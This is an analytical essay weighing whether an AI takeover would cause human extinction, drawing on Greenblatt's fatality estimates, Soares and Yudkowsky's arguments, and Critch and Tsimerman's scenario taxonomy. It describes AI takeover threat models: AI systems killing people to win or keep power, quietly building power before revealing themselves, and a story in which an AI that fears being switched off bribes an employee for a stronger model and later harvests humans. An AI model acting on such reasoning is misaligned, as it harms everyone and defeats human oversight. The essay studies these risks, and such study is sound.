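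One team argued that a single uncontacted tribe could keep humanity from going extinct if it isolated itself fully. Under the tournament's rules, though, humanity would have counted as extinct if only a tribe of a few hundred people survived.

The argument about motive is stronger than the one about logistics in one respect, because it could hold even if killing remote people were easy. An AI that gains nothing by killing a harmless villager has no reason to spend even a little effort on it. But for a system with millions of idle machines, searching an island might take a negligible share of its resources, and a slight suspicion that the islanders could cause trouble one day might be enough reason to do it.

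Some forecasters also thought that people could die without an AI trying to kill them. An AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or remove oxygen from the air to stop metal from rusting. Rival AI systems might destroy humanity while fighting each other. These scenarios are speculative, but an AI that changed the atmosphere would not need to find remote people, who depend on the same air as everyone else. The scenarios also challenge RAND's condition that an AI must have extinction as its objective, because an AI could change the atmosphere for a purpose unrelated to humans and kill them as a side effect.

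### One blow or a long search

Most of the evidence for human resilience comes from disasters that end. A volcano stops erupting, an epidemic runs short of people to infect, and survivors can begin to recover. An AI that remained active could adapt to what the survivors did.

Beckstead classes runaway AI with alien invasion as an "overkill" scenario. He writes that refuges would be of limited use against such powerful hostile forces, which would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors, but he doesn't argue the point at length. Turchin and Green think a hostile AI might decide that hunting down small groups in remote places would take too many resources, but add that its calculation could change over time. They also imagine islanders outlasting a rebellion of military drones, which eventually run out of fuel and ammunition. That would work only if no person or machine resupplied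 the drones.

Continued attacks could eventually kill everyone who survived the first blow. As a rough calculation, suppose that 820 groups survive it and that each has a 10% chance every year of being found and destroyed. After 64 years, about one group would remain on average (820 × 0.9^64 ≈ 1). After a century, there would be about a 2% chance that any group was left. The last section used the same arithmetic to show that a small but steady chance of regaining power would almost certainly bring recovery in the end.

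But survivors can have children and found new settlements. If the number of groups grew by 2% a year and the searchers destroyed only 1% of them a year, humanity would survive. To kill everyone, the searchers would have to destroy groups faster than new ones formed until none were left. Nobody knows the real rates, which would depend on how well people could hide and how much effort the AI put into the search.

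Making the Earth uninhabitable would remove the need to search for people. Dispersal protects people because most disasters are worse in some places than in others, so it would help very little if every place became lethal. Beckstead likewise thinks refuges would be of little use against very long-term environmental damage. Causing such damage would still require a great deal of industry, and people who remained in control of their governments might notice and stop it.

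The resilience argument is therefore strongest against a single attack by an AI that people can still fight. It gives good reason to doubt that one engineered epidemic or one nuclear war would kill everyone. It is much weaker against an AI that has already won, because that AI could take its time. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* makes this point, arguing that an AI would take control before killing everyone.

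None of this evidence makes a loss of control less likely. The people most likely to survive are often those with the least influence over the rest of the world. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island might survive an AI takeover without knowing it had happened, but they could not vote the AI out of power, switch off its data centres or retake control of its armies.

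## Whether AI that took control would kill everyone

In its reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show that resistance is hopeless, and most people then give up. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI might therefore take control while killing very few people, and it could kill the rest later, by any method and at any speed.

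The numbers are about right. They leave out the soldiers and other civilians who died in the five days of fighting, but a few thousand more deaths would still bring the total to less than a tenth of one percent of the population. The example fails because the occupation lasted only five years. The Dutch government escaped to London, the Allies fought on, and Germany lost the war in 1945. An AI that wanted permanent control would have to defeat every country, including several with nuclear weapons, and leave nobody outside who could come to the rescue. The death toll in Rotterdam is a poor guide to how many deaths that would take.

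The same occupation is better evidence for the second half of the reply. After the surrender, when they controlled the population registers, the police and the railways, the Germans and their collaborators murdered about 100,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands. Far more people died under the occupation than in the conquest. But tens of thousands of Jews survived, many of them in hiding, until the occupiers were beaten. The Observatory thinks an AI would face no such deadline. It could also get people to help, for example by ordering one group to kill another, or by giving a few people a false reason to make a weapon.

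But being able to kill everyone isn't a reason to do it. The occupiers left most Dutch people alive because they had uses for them and no wish to kill them. The killing step would be true only if an AI in power had a motive for killing everyone, or did something else that killed everyone as a side effect.

### Three routes from a takeover to mass death

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, considered both possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he puts a number on each step, so readers can see where they disagree with him. He assumes that AI systems working flagrantly against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. By extinction he means that the takeover leads to every human's death within 300 years. He describes three routes:

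- AI systems kill people to win power or to keep it.
- AI industry grows until it destroys the conditions people need to live.
- AI systems actively want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them.

The number of people who die in a struggle for power depends largely on how strong the AI is. An AI only a little stronger than its opponents might release a pandemic because it couldn't otherwise be confident of winning, while a much stronger one could leave people alive at little risk to itself. Failed attempts to take control could also kill many people.

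An AI might still have a reason to kill people after it had taken control. Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that people who had built one superintelligence could build another. Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. One reader replied that several AI guards for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the human fed.

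The second route does not require AI to be hostile. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Human civilisation uses about 20 trillion watts of power. If an AI economy started from there and doubled its power use every year, using nuclear fusion for example, after about 13 years it would be releasing heat as fast as the Earth absorbs it from the sun. The whole planet would warm by tens of degrees, including remote places such as the Sahara and North Sentinel Island. Soares adds that an AI might surround the sun with collectors to gather all its light, which would freeze the Earth.

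Greenblatt and Soares both think everyone would die if AI systems held all power and had no motive of any kind to keep people alive. They disagree about how likely AI systems are to lack such a motive.

Greenblatt considers the third route unlikely. AI systems learn from enormous amounts of material about humans, so they might develop strong and peculiar preferences about what humans should be like. For example, a system might rewire everyone's brain to approve of it, which would count as killing them under his definition. But he expects that most AI systems, after reflection, would not care so specifically about the people alive now.

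### How the numbers add up

Greenblatt thinks most of the danger comes from industrial expansion. He starts with an 85% chance that the AI systems have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a small motive is enough. He multiplies these to get 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He then allows for a 30% chance that the motive is large, which raises the 80% to about 85%, and for the possibility that the AI systems don't want rapid growth. He ends up with about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

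| Route | Chance that everyone dies | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| Killing to win or keep power | 5% | About a quarter of people die on average |
| All three | About 25% | About half of people die on average |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. That sum counts some cases twice, because an AI could both want people dead and run an industry that would kill them anyway. If the routes are independent, the total is 22.5% (1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), but the difference is too small to matter in guesses this rough.

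Greenblatt's figure of one half combines two kinds of outcome. Everyone dies in 25% of cases, and in the other 75% about 35% of people die on average, so the expected share is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or 51%. This average covers outcomes ranging from a takeover that kills almost no one to the death of every human, so it isn't a prediction that half of people would die.

In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%, apparently from industrial expansion alone, compared with his earlier estimate of 15%. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

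### Why a faint concern might be enough

The 85% is the chance that AI systems that had overthrown humanity would have even a very small motive to keep people alive, which helps explain why it is so high. Greenblatt thinks a motive that small could be enough, because keeping people alive would take so little of the AI systems' resources.

His reasoning concerns an AI trying to settle as much of the universe as it can. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach, so with every delay the AI can reach fewer of them. He thinks that building shelters and moving people into them before its industry ruined the planet would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and that it would lose well under a billionth of everything it could eventually own. To leave the Earth livable, it would have to give up more, though probably still less than a billionth. To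 keep people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains that run on computers, it might give up a trillionth.

Paul Christiano, whose warning about an irreversible loss of control appeared in the September news, made a similar calculation in a reply to Soares's essay. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Human societies spend far more than that on things most people hardly care about, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If AI systems have even slightly similar motives, some might spend as small a share on us. Christiano thinks it possible that an AI would care nothing for people and kill them incidentally while taking resources, but he thinks other causes of death are more likely, especially a war between AI systems in which none could safely wait.

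A faint concern would protect people only from incidental death. It would not restrain an AI that needed to kill them to win, or one that strongly wanted them dead. Nor would it necessarily save anything else. An AI could boil the oceans while a few billion people sat in shelters. And there are cases where a faint concern would fail even against industrial expansion:

- The AI is impatient, so that a month's delay now matters far more to it than a billionth of its eventual wealth.
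- Several AI systems are racing for resources and can't agree to slow down, so any one that stopped for humans would fall behind.
- The AI would like to keep people alive but never gets around to it, as people and organisations often neglect cheap things they care about only slightly.

An AI might acquire this concern in training, or it might keep people alive because someone else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt imagines the AI later meeting aliens that would reward it for having kept humans alive. He also takes seriously "acausal trade", a proposed kind of bargain between parties who never meet or communicate. Each works out what the other wants and provides it, because it predicts that the other is doing the same.

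His estimate depends heavily on these exotic bargains. He later put the chance that AI systems would care enough for their own reasons at only about 35%, and attributed perhaps 60% of his hope to trade. If a reader accepts the 35% but gives no weight to trade, the chance that people survive industrial expansion falls to about 30% (0.35 × 0.85). If the rest of his reasoning stays the same, the overall chance of extinction then rises from about 25% to a little under half. Many people who call AI extinction absurd would presumably find bargains with unseen aliens at least as hard to believe.

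### The case that AI would not care, or not in the right way

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the best-known case that an AI that took control would kill everyone. The research leaders at MIRI, where both work, put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. For anyone who expects extinction to come through a takeover, that estimate is the chance that AI both takes control and then kills everyone. Anyone who accepts it must therefore think an AI that took control would be at least 90% likely to kill everyone, since two events together can't be more likely than the second is once the first has happened.

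*Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, mainly argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that AI is unlikely to care about us even a little.

The first point is aimed at people who expect AI to find us useful. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page on the site, gives the example of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research. He believed that an AI that liked making things simple would love humans because they are so good at it. Others expect an AI with artistic tastes to keep people around to make art. But an AI with either taste could probably build something that simplified things or made art better than people do, using fewer resources.

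Soares's older essay makes the same point with animals. The horse population fell dramatically once people had cars, while cows are still plentiful because nobody can yet turn the matter in a cow into something people want more. But plenty of horses are still alive because some people like having them around, which shows how the argument could fail. Soares accepts this and says an AI that enjoyed having humans around more than anything it could make out of them would not kill us, but he doubts that anyone knows how to build one.

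The second point is harder to establish. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that niceness isn't a single scale. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time may have motives unlike kindness that happen to produce kind behaviour in today's conditions. Once it could reshape the world, those motives might produce different behaviour. So current chatbots' pleasant behaviour is weak evidence about what a far more powerful system would do.

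They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI did come to care slightly about "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, in which case humanity would last until someone wished for its destruction. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. It might load everyone into a simulation and leave them there, permanently ruled by whoever first learned to control the simulation. Or it might edit people until it liked them better, much as a kind-hearted human with enough power might edit the mosquitoes that kill children.

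Yudkowsky and Soares say these are examples, not predictions. They mean that an AI could care about humans in many ways, few of which would turn out well for us. Several of the examples do not involve extinction. People whom an AI had edited, confined or stored in a simulation would have lost all power over their future, and some might prefer to be dead, but most would be alive in the ordinary sense. The examples are good evidence that an AI with a little concern for people might not give them a good life, but much weaker evidence that everyone would die.

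*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* calls human extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival, but says that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. The warning would be right even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend.

### How much a slight preference would buy

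Yudkowsky has also disputed the argument that an AI would spare humanity because doing so would take so little of its resources, in an essay on why a superintelligence would not leave the Earth even a little sunlight. The argument is that the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI gathering the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving it. He replies that a billionaire won't give a stranger $77 merely because it is a tiny share of his fortune.

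A reader replying to Greenblatt in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* illustrated this point with fruit. If you value peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, you buy only peaches, rather than spending 1% of your fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them and still give them nothing, because it always has a better use for the same matter. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. On this view, the AI's decision depends on how much it could do with that galaxy, regardless of the billion others it has.

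Greenblatt replied that he had meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of what it owned to keep people alive, however much that turned out to be. People often have motives of this kind. He suggested that even people who judge actions mostly by their consequences would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or wipe out aliens to take their planet, because they also care about how they treat those who already exist.

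This reply shows that such motives are possible, since humans have them, but not that AI systems would have them. Critics said Greenblatt was generalising from one species, and that if an AI respected other beings' wishes, researchers would already have solved most of the alignment problem. Greenblatt answered that he expected a small amount of such respect even without serious work on alignment, partly because humans acquired some without being designed to. Both sides are guessing about minds that don't exist yet. Human behaviour is the only example of how a species with great power treats weaker ones, and humans have a mixed record with horses, cows and whales.

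Greenblatt put the chance that AI would care even a little at 85%. One reader of the Redwood Research version accepted the outline of his argument but put the chance at no more than 10–15%, attributing about 1% to preferences from training and most of the rest to aliens. Nobody in the exchange had data that could settle which estimate was closer.

Some of the remaining dispute is about what counts as dying. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares told Christiano he thought AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like humans. He expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he did not count as survival. He also thought it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and said he was not claiming high confidence that humanity would get no future at all.

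Greenblatt counts an upload as death only if the person never agreed to it and would still object after thinking it over. Another reader thought storing everyone as files would take fewer resources and give an AI more flexibility, since it could later revive them for any buyer. Greenblatt answered that the main drawback of either plan for the AI was the delay while it gathered people up, which was about the same whether it scanned them or housed them. Two people who both expect everyone to be stored as files could therefore give very different probabilities of extinction, depending on whether they count that as survival.

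### Whether killing would help an AI win

Sparing people would take few of an AI's resources only if it had already taken control or was sure to. Several people who responded to Greenblatt's notes thought the struggle for power was the most likely cause of mass death, and that he had understated how deadly it could be.

Greenblatt had been persuaded partly by the history of coups, which usually kill a small share of a country's people. His critics replied that a general who seizes a country wants people to govern and risks sanctions if he commits mass murder. They argued that an AI with its own robots would need neither subjects nor trading partners, and would gain from killing its only intelligent opponents as soon as it could manage without them. Greenblatt answered that some regimes live off minerals and need few of their citizens, yet their coups are often fairly bloodless too. That is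 a fair answer about subjects, but it doesn't address sanctions, because foreign governments can restrain a general but could not restrain an AI that had defeated them all.

His better argument is about timing. While people can still fight back, an AI that starts killing them in large numbers reveals itself and provokes the strongest possible response, so it may do better to build up its power quietly. Once people can no longer fight back, killing them adds little to its security. In AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast he cites as an example, AI systems kill humanity only at the end, when doing so makes almost no difference to their control. The AI's strongest reason to kill would come between those two stages, when it could survive a war but couldn't be sure of winning. Nobody knows how long that period would last, or whether there would be one.

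One reader suggested that an AI could take an easier route by starting a nuclear war, as long as enough robots, power stations and factories survived for it to rebuild. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. The toll is much higher in the most pessimistic model in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, but even there billions of people survive, and the AI would still have to decide what to do about them.

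Competition between AI systems would make killing more likely, as Greenblatt accepts. An AI might not wait for a safer plan if it feared that another would seize power first. Having many rogue systems in different positions also makes it more likely that at least one would gain from a pandemic.

### Extinction with and without a takeover

Yudkowsky, Soares and Greenblatt all ask what AI systems would do once they held power. AI could also help to kill nearly everyone without holding power. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill. They use "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, which is broader than extinction, and they leave out falling birth rates. They illustrate each of their five categories with a short story for people who ask how AI could end humanity.

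| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Does AI take over first? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots become most of the workers, consumers and voters; solar panels replace farms; people starve | AI gains power gradually, without seizing it |
| States | Automated drone fleets turn border incidents into a world war | No |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting its government releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff | No |
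| Individuals | People who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in simulated worlds, then carry it out | No |
| AI systems | Two AI systems seize power, stop needing people and use them as raw material | Yes |

Critch and Tsimerman's categories cover every case by construction, because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did, and they sort the intentional cases by who intended the killing. A scenario that fits more than one category goes into the first it fits. Covering every case doesn't make any of the scenarios likely, and they give no probabilities.

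In the first story, nobody plans any harm. Customers come to prefer machines to human staff, and politicians promise to follow their AI advisers. Some countries then grant robots legal rights, including the vote. By 2030 robots produce and buy most goods, and covering fields with solar panels is more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they are now a small minority with little money. The machines kill those who turn violent, and most of the others starve. The story takes the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe and continues it until it becomes deadly. The dates already look too early, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them.

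The drone war could happen without an AI that has aims of its own. Leaders who want to look tough write "red lines" into their drones' software, each violation triggers an attack that crosses another line, and any leader who tries to loosen the rules looks weak. The company scenario also depends on human fear and loyalty. Its staff come to trust their employer more than their country, and its leaders release the pathogen when another robotics company comes under attack. Someone who doubts that AI will ever rule anything would still have reason to worry about both scenarios.

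But the evidence of human resilience applies most directly to the three stories without a takeover. Each ends with one burst of killing, and none clearly ends with the death of every human. The drone war kills "almost all" people, the pathogen kills "most", and the attack by individuals kills "most or all". The company's vaccinated employees would presumably survive. No AI in these stories is both able and motivated to look for survivors.

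The fifth story has a different order of events. A social media company's AI begins to worry that people might switch it off. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of another AI company, who hands over a copy of a more powerful system. The two systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. Some people accept them as a new government and others refuse. The AI systems and their human allies win the war that follows, in which a large part of humanity dies.

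Then the killing stops for a while. The survivors lead pleasant, entertaining lives, and many fall in love with AI companions whose job is to keep them calm. Meanwhile, the AI systems build enough robots to run the economy without people. The survivors don't notice because they no longer have any power to investigate. The systems wait until the last human job has gone, then start to harvest living things, including people, for fuel and building material.

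## What disbelief in extinction implies about loss of control

The killing at the end of that story is a separate step from the seizure of power, and people disagree widely about how likely it is to follow. Greenblatt's rough estimate is 25%, while the views of MIRI's research leaders imply at least 90%. The higher the figure someone accepts, the more strongly calling extinction absurd implies that they also doubt loss of control.

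### A ceiling on the chance of a takeover

Let T be an AI takeover and E be human extinction caused by AI, both before some chosen date. P(T) and P(E) are their probabilities. P(E|T) is the probability of extinction if a takeover happens, which measures the strength of the killing step. A takeover that leads to extinction is one way for E to come about, so E must be at least as likely as that combination:

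P(E) ≥ P(T) × P(E|T)

Dividing both sides by P(E|T), as long as it isn't zero, gives:

P(T) ≤ P(E) / P(E|T)

Anyone who estimates both the probability of extinction and the probability that an AI would kill everyone after taking over has therefore also set a maximum probability for takeover. A critic might, for example, put extinction at 0.38%, the median estimate among superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in short-range forecasting) in the 2022 tournament.

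| P(E\|T): chance that a takeover kills everyone | Highest possible P(T) |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 7.6% |
| 1% | 38% |

A critic who thinks a takeover has only a 0.38% chance of killing everyone could believe that takeover is certain and still think extinction is very unlikely.

Greenblatt wrote in his notes for Redwood Research that people probably shouldn't act differently if they come to think a takeover is 90% likely to cause extinction, rather than 10%. But the difference matters a lot for the implausibility objection. If the probability of extinction is 0.38%, the probability of takeover is at most 3.8% when takeover is 10% likely to cause extinction, and at most 0.42% when it is 90% likely to.

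The true chance of a takeover could be well below the ceiling. If half of the 0.38% came from people using obedient AI systems to kill everyone, only 0.19% would be left for takeovers, and every ceiling in the table would halve. The ceiling also depends on dates, because an AI that seized power in 2095 and took fifty years to kill everyone would count towards takeover by 2100 but not extinction by 2100. Greenblatt's 25% allows 300 years for the deaths, so the chance that they all happen before 2100 should be lower than 25%, and the ceiling higher than 1.5%.

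### Ruling out extinction

Updating a probability shows the same dependence. Suppose someone puts the chance of a takeover at 30% and thinks AI could cause extinction only by taking over. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 300 contain a takeover. If a takeover has a 25% chance of killing everyone, humanity dies out in 75 of those 300. Learning that AI will not cause extinction rules out those 75 futures. Of the 925 that remain, 225 contain a takeover, so the probability of a takeover falls from 30% to about 24%.

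If a takeover has a 95% chance of killing everyone, the person has to cross out 285 futures. Only 15 of the remaining 715 contain a takeover, so the probability of takeover falls to about 2%.

In general, ruling out extinction multiplies the odds of a takeover by the chance that a takeover would leave survivors. The odds here start at 3 to 7, and that chance is 0.75 in one case and 0.05 in the other.

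The more confident someone is that a takeover would kill everyone, the more the implausibility of extinction counts against takeover. If Yudkowsky and Soares conceded that extinction is absurd, they would have to give up nearly all their belief in a takeover as well. People who expect survivors can concede it and remain worried. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%. Billions of deaths would still fall short of extinction, so his probability that a takeover would cause extinction should be lower still. Even if it were 50%, ruling out extinction would lower the 30% chance of takeover in the example only to about 18%.

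Ruling out extinction would barely change some people's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a 20% chance of "doom" is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe. For example, AI might leave humanity the solar system and keep the rest of the reachable universe. Suppose someone uses "doom" to mean extinction and gives it a 20% chance, and gives existential catastrophe of any kind a 95% chance. If they then rule out extinction, the chance of catastrophe only falls to 75 out of the remaining 80 percentage points, or about 94%.

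### Why "probably" breaks the argument

A critic might want to avoid all these numbers and argue as follows:

- If AI takes over, everyone will probably die.
- It isn't probable that everyone will die.
- So AI will not take over.

This looks like a standard valid argument (if A then B; not B; so not A). Yalcin (2012) gave a counterexample to this form for cases where the "then" part contains a word like "likely". An urn holds 100 marbles. Of the 40 big ones, 30 are red, and of the 60 small ones, 10 are red. Someone draws a marble at random and hides it under a cup. If the marble is big, it's likely red. It isn't likely red, because only 40 of the 100 marbles are red. But it doesn't follow that the marble isn't big, since there is a 40% chance that it is.

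Even the weaker conclusion, that AI probably won't take over, doesn't follow. If the chance of a takeover were 90% and a takeover had a 51% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction would be about 46%. Both of the critic's premises would be true, but a takeover would still be very likely. To get from doubt about extinction to doubt about takeover, the critic needs to say how probable each step is.

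### Which belief to give up

The inequality also works in the other direction. Someone who puts takeover at 30% and the killing step at 95% has to put extinction at 28.5% or more. If a critic persuades them that the right figure is 0.38%, they have several ways to make their beliefs fit together:

- They can keep the 95% and cut takeover to 0.4%.
- They can keep the 30% and cut the killing step to about 1.3%.
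- They can cut both by the same factor, which brings takeover to about 3.5% and the killing step to about 11%.

They could also decide that the critic was wrong and go back to 28.5%. The inequality permits all of these.

Astronomers faced the same kind of choice in the nineteenth century. Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that every planet was known, and astronomers soon found Neptune close to where he said it would be. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so he proposed another planet, Vulcan. As Gershman (2019) recounts, several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan and Le Verrier died believing in it, but it didn't exist. Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet, so this time Newton's theory was wrong.

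Under the Duhem–Quine thesis, a failed prediction counts against a group of assumptions without showing which one is false. Le Verrier reasoned the same way about Uranus and Mercury, and was right only about Uranus. Finding the fault took separate evidence about particular assumptions, which came from telescopes for Uranus and from a better theory for Mercury.

For AI, the separate evidence is the critic's reason for disbelieving extinction. Critics usually have some idea why it would not happen. The example of the 1,000 futures left this out, because the person in it learned only that extinction would not happen, not why.

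Suppose someone doubts that AI will cause human extinction because they think humans are resilient. Evidence about bunkers, remote islands and the size of a viable population bears on whether an AI takeover would kill everyone. A person who starts with a 30% chance of takeover and a 95% chance that a takeover would kill everyone might read this evidence and cut the second figure to 1%. Their estimate of extinction then falls from 28.5% to 0.3%, but their estimate of takeover stays at 30%.

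This is a problem for anyone who uses resilience to dismiss AI doom in general. The more likely it is that some people would survive a takeover, the higher the chance of takeover can be for a given chance of extinction. A critic can't show that a takeover is very unlikely by combining MIRI's 95% with the 0.38% from an argument that the 95% is far too high.

Human resilience could make takeover somewhat harder if an AI could win only by killing most of the people who opposed it. But in such a fight, the resilience of armies and governments would matter more than that of remote villagers.

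Other reasons count directly against takeover, such as Newport's doubt that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. These reasons don't depend on extinction being implausible.

Some arguments contain both kinds of reason. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* assumes for the sake of argument that a general superintelligence emerges, then describes checkpoints on any path from there to extinction. Only the obstacles that an AI would meet before it had power make takeover less likely. The difficulty of finding the last survivors, for example, would arise only afterwards.

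### How firm the disbelief is

Some people can't say why they disbelieve in extinction and are making a Moorean shift. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, argued that confidence alone doesn't make this reasonable, because people can be confident through wishful thinking or denial. But when people reason well, their confidence tends to follow their evidence, so it can be an indirect sign that the evidence is good.

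He gives an example in *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?* (2014). Four friends each work out how to split a restaurant bill. Three get $18.62 per person and the fourth gets $16.27. It's reasonable to think the fourth is wrong even before anyone finds the mistake, because three people are unlikely to have made the same one.

McPherson proposes five signs that a belief has this kind of support:

- People are very confident of it.
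- People outside philosophy widely share it.
- Giving it up would mean giving up many other beliefs.
- It fits with trusted ways of finding things out, such as observation and expecting past patterns to continue.
- Nobody has a good explanation of why people would believe it even if it were false.

The belief that you have hands does well on all five. McPherson's other test case, the belief that it is fine to drink milk, does fairly well on the first two and badly on the rest. He concludes that the milk drinker can't simply dismiss the arguments for vegetarianism.

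The belief that AI will not kill everyone seems closer to the milk than to the hands. Many people are very confident of it, but the polling from September suggests, for what it is worth, that many others are not. Giving it up would change people's plans more than their picture of the world, since almost everything they believe about physics, history and each other could stay as it was. Humanity has survived everything so far, which is a pattern, but most species that ever lived are extinct, and no human could be around to record an exception to the pattern. People also badly want to survive, which might lead them to believe they will whether or not it is true. (Belief in extinction has similar explanations available, including the films and "primal fears" mentioned earlier.)

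McPherson also requires the belief to be much better supported than the opposing premises taken together. If the two are close in support, the reasonable response is to suspend judgement.

Taking the premises together does help the critic somewhat. If each of the four premises behind the September warnings had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. But a takeover needs only the first three, which would have a 51% chance of all being true. Someone could reasonably think that the four premises are probably not all true, and still think it slightly more likely than not that the first three are.

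Another objection is that plausibility is a poor guide when the subject is theoretical. Rinard's *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* gives the example of special relativity, which conflicts with the ordinary idea that two events either happen at the same time or don't. A rival theory keeps the ordinary idea and predicts the same observations. Most physicists and philosophers reject the rival because it is more complicated, so they let an abstract preference for simple theories outweigh common sense. Rinard concludes that people have to examine an argument's premises one at a time, and can't dismiss the argument just because its conclusion is shocking and its premises are theoretical.

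A defender of Moore could reply that the ordinary idea about time was never as secure as the knowledge that one has hands. Rinard anticipates this reply, and it has some force, but it doesn't help much here because a forecast of humanity's survival is also less secure than that knowledge. Her argument doesn't show, however, that the premises about AI are well supported. The preference for simple theories has a long record of success in science, and nothing comparable supports the claim that a superintelligence would have no use for us.

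Doubt about one's own reasoning also limits how low an estimate can reasonably go. *X-Risk Agnosticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes being open to a cut from 1% to 0.1% but finding it hard to imagine a single objection, a "universal acid", that would work against every argument for the risk. Suppose a critic's argument puts extinction at one in a million, but the critic allows a 5% chance that the argument is flawed and would put the risk at 2% if it is. The overall estimate is then about 0.1% (0.05 × 0.02), a thousand times higher than the argument alone suggests. If a takeover has a 25% chance of leading to extinction, the ceiling on the probability of takeover rises from 1 in 250,000 to 0.4%.

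Finally, some people disbelieve in extinction because they distrust extreme predictions. Prophets have announced the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. Forecasters often begin similarly, with a reference class, which is a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. Freitas-Groff (2023) collected such classes for AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, while noting that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented.

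Unlike resilience, distrust of extreme predictions also counts against takeover. "Machines will rule the world" is an extreme prediction that people have been making for a long time, so a critic can consistently doubt both outcomes. But takeover should probably lose less credibility than extinction, because small groups have often seized power from much larger ones, whereas humanity has never died out. The claim that a loss of power would be permanent deserves more suspicion. This distrust can also count against predictions that come true, as it would have in 1930 against the idea that a single bomb could destroy a city.

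Critics who are unsure why they find human extinction absurd could imagine that AI systems already run the armies, factories and power grids, and that nobody can remove them. If the death of every human still seems absurd, they doubt that a takeover would lead to extinction, which gives them little reason to doubt the takeover itself. If it no longer seems absurd, they had doubted that a takeover would happen.

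## Which step sceptics say they reject

Critics who publish their objections usually give reasons, and these often show which of the four premises behind the September warnings the critics doubt: capability, unintended aims, taking power or the killing step. Doubts about any of the first three usually count against loss of control as well as extinction. Some critics doubt several premises, and others object to the whole discussion without denying any of them.

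### Marcus and the killing step

Gary Marcus challenges the killing step more directly than most. In his September post he asks readers to imagine that superintelligent machines are trying to take over the world and that nobody can unplug them. Even then, he writes, someone has to explain how this would lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He says he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction address this with any sophistication. He thinks the best attempt is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he calls its account of how AI might kill everyone weak and unconvincing.

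The demand is fair, since people are so numerous and scattered. But Marcus makes it only after granting that superintelligent machines want to rule the world and that nobody can unplug them. In that case humans have already lost control or are about to, so his question can't be a reason to think they would keep it.

His other reasons are about timing. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", and he says superintelligence doesn't exist yet, though it presumably will. A reader could agree with all of this and still expect an AI takeover in 2050.

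Marcus also complains that people who predict doom are in effect imagining a war between humans and machines, but know nothing about how war works. If humans would fight better than the pessimists suppose, a takeover is less likely as well as extinction, because the outcome of a war determines who ends up with power.

He scorns extinction scenarios, but not everything Coxon wrote. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes his first reaction, from a post called *Two dire warnings*. He disagreed with Coxon about timing and thought Coxon exaggerated, but found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the two companies "disconcerting (and plausible)".

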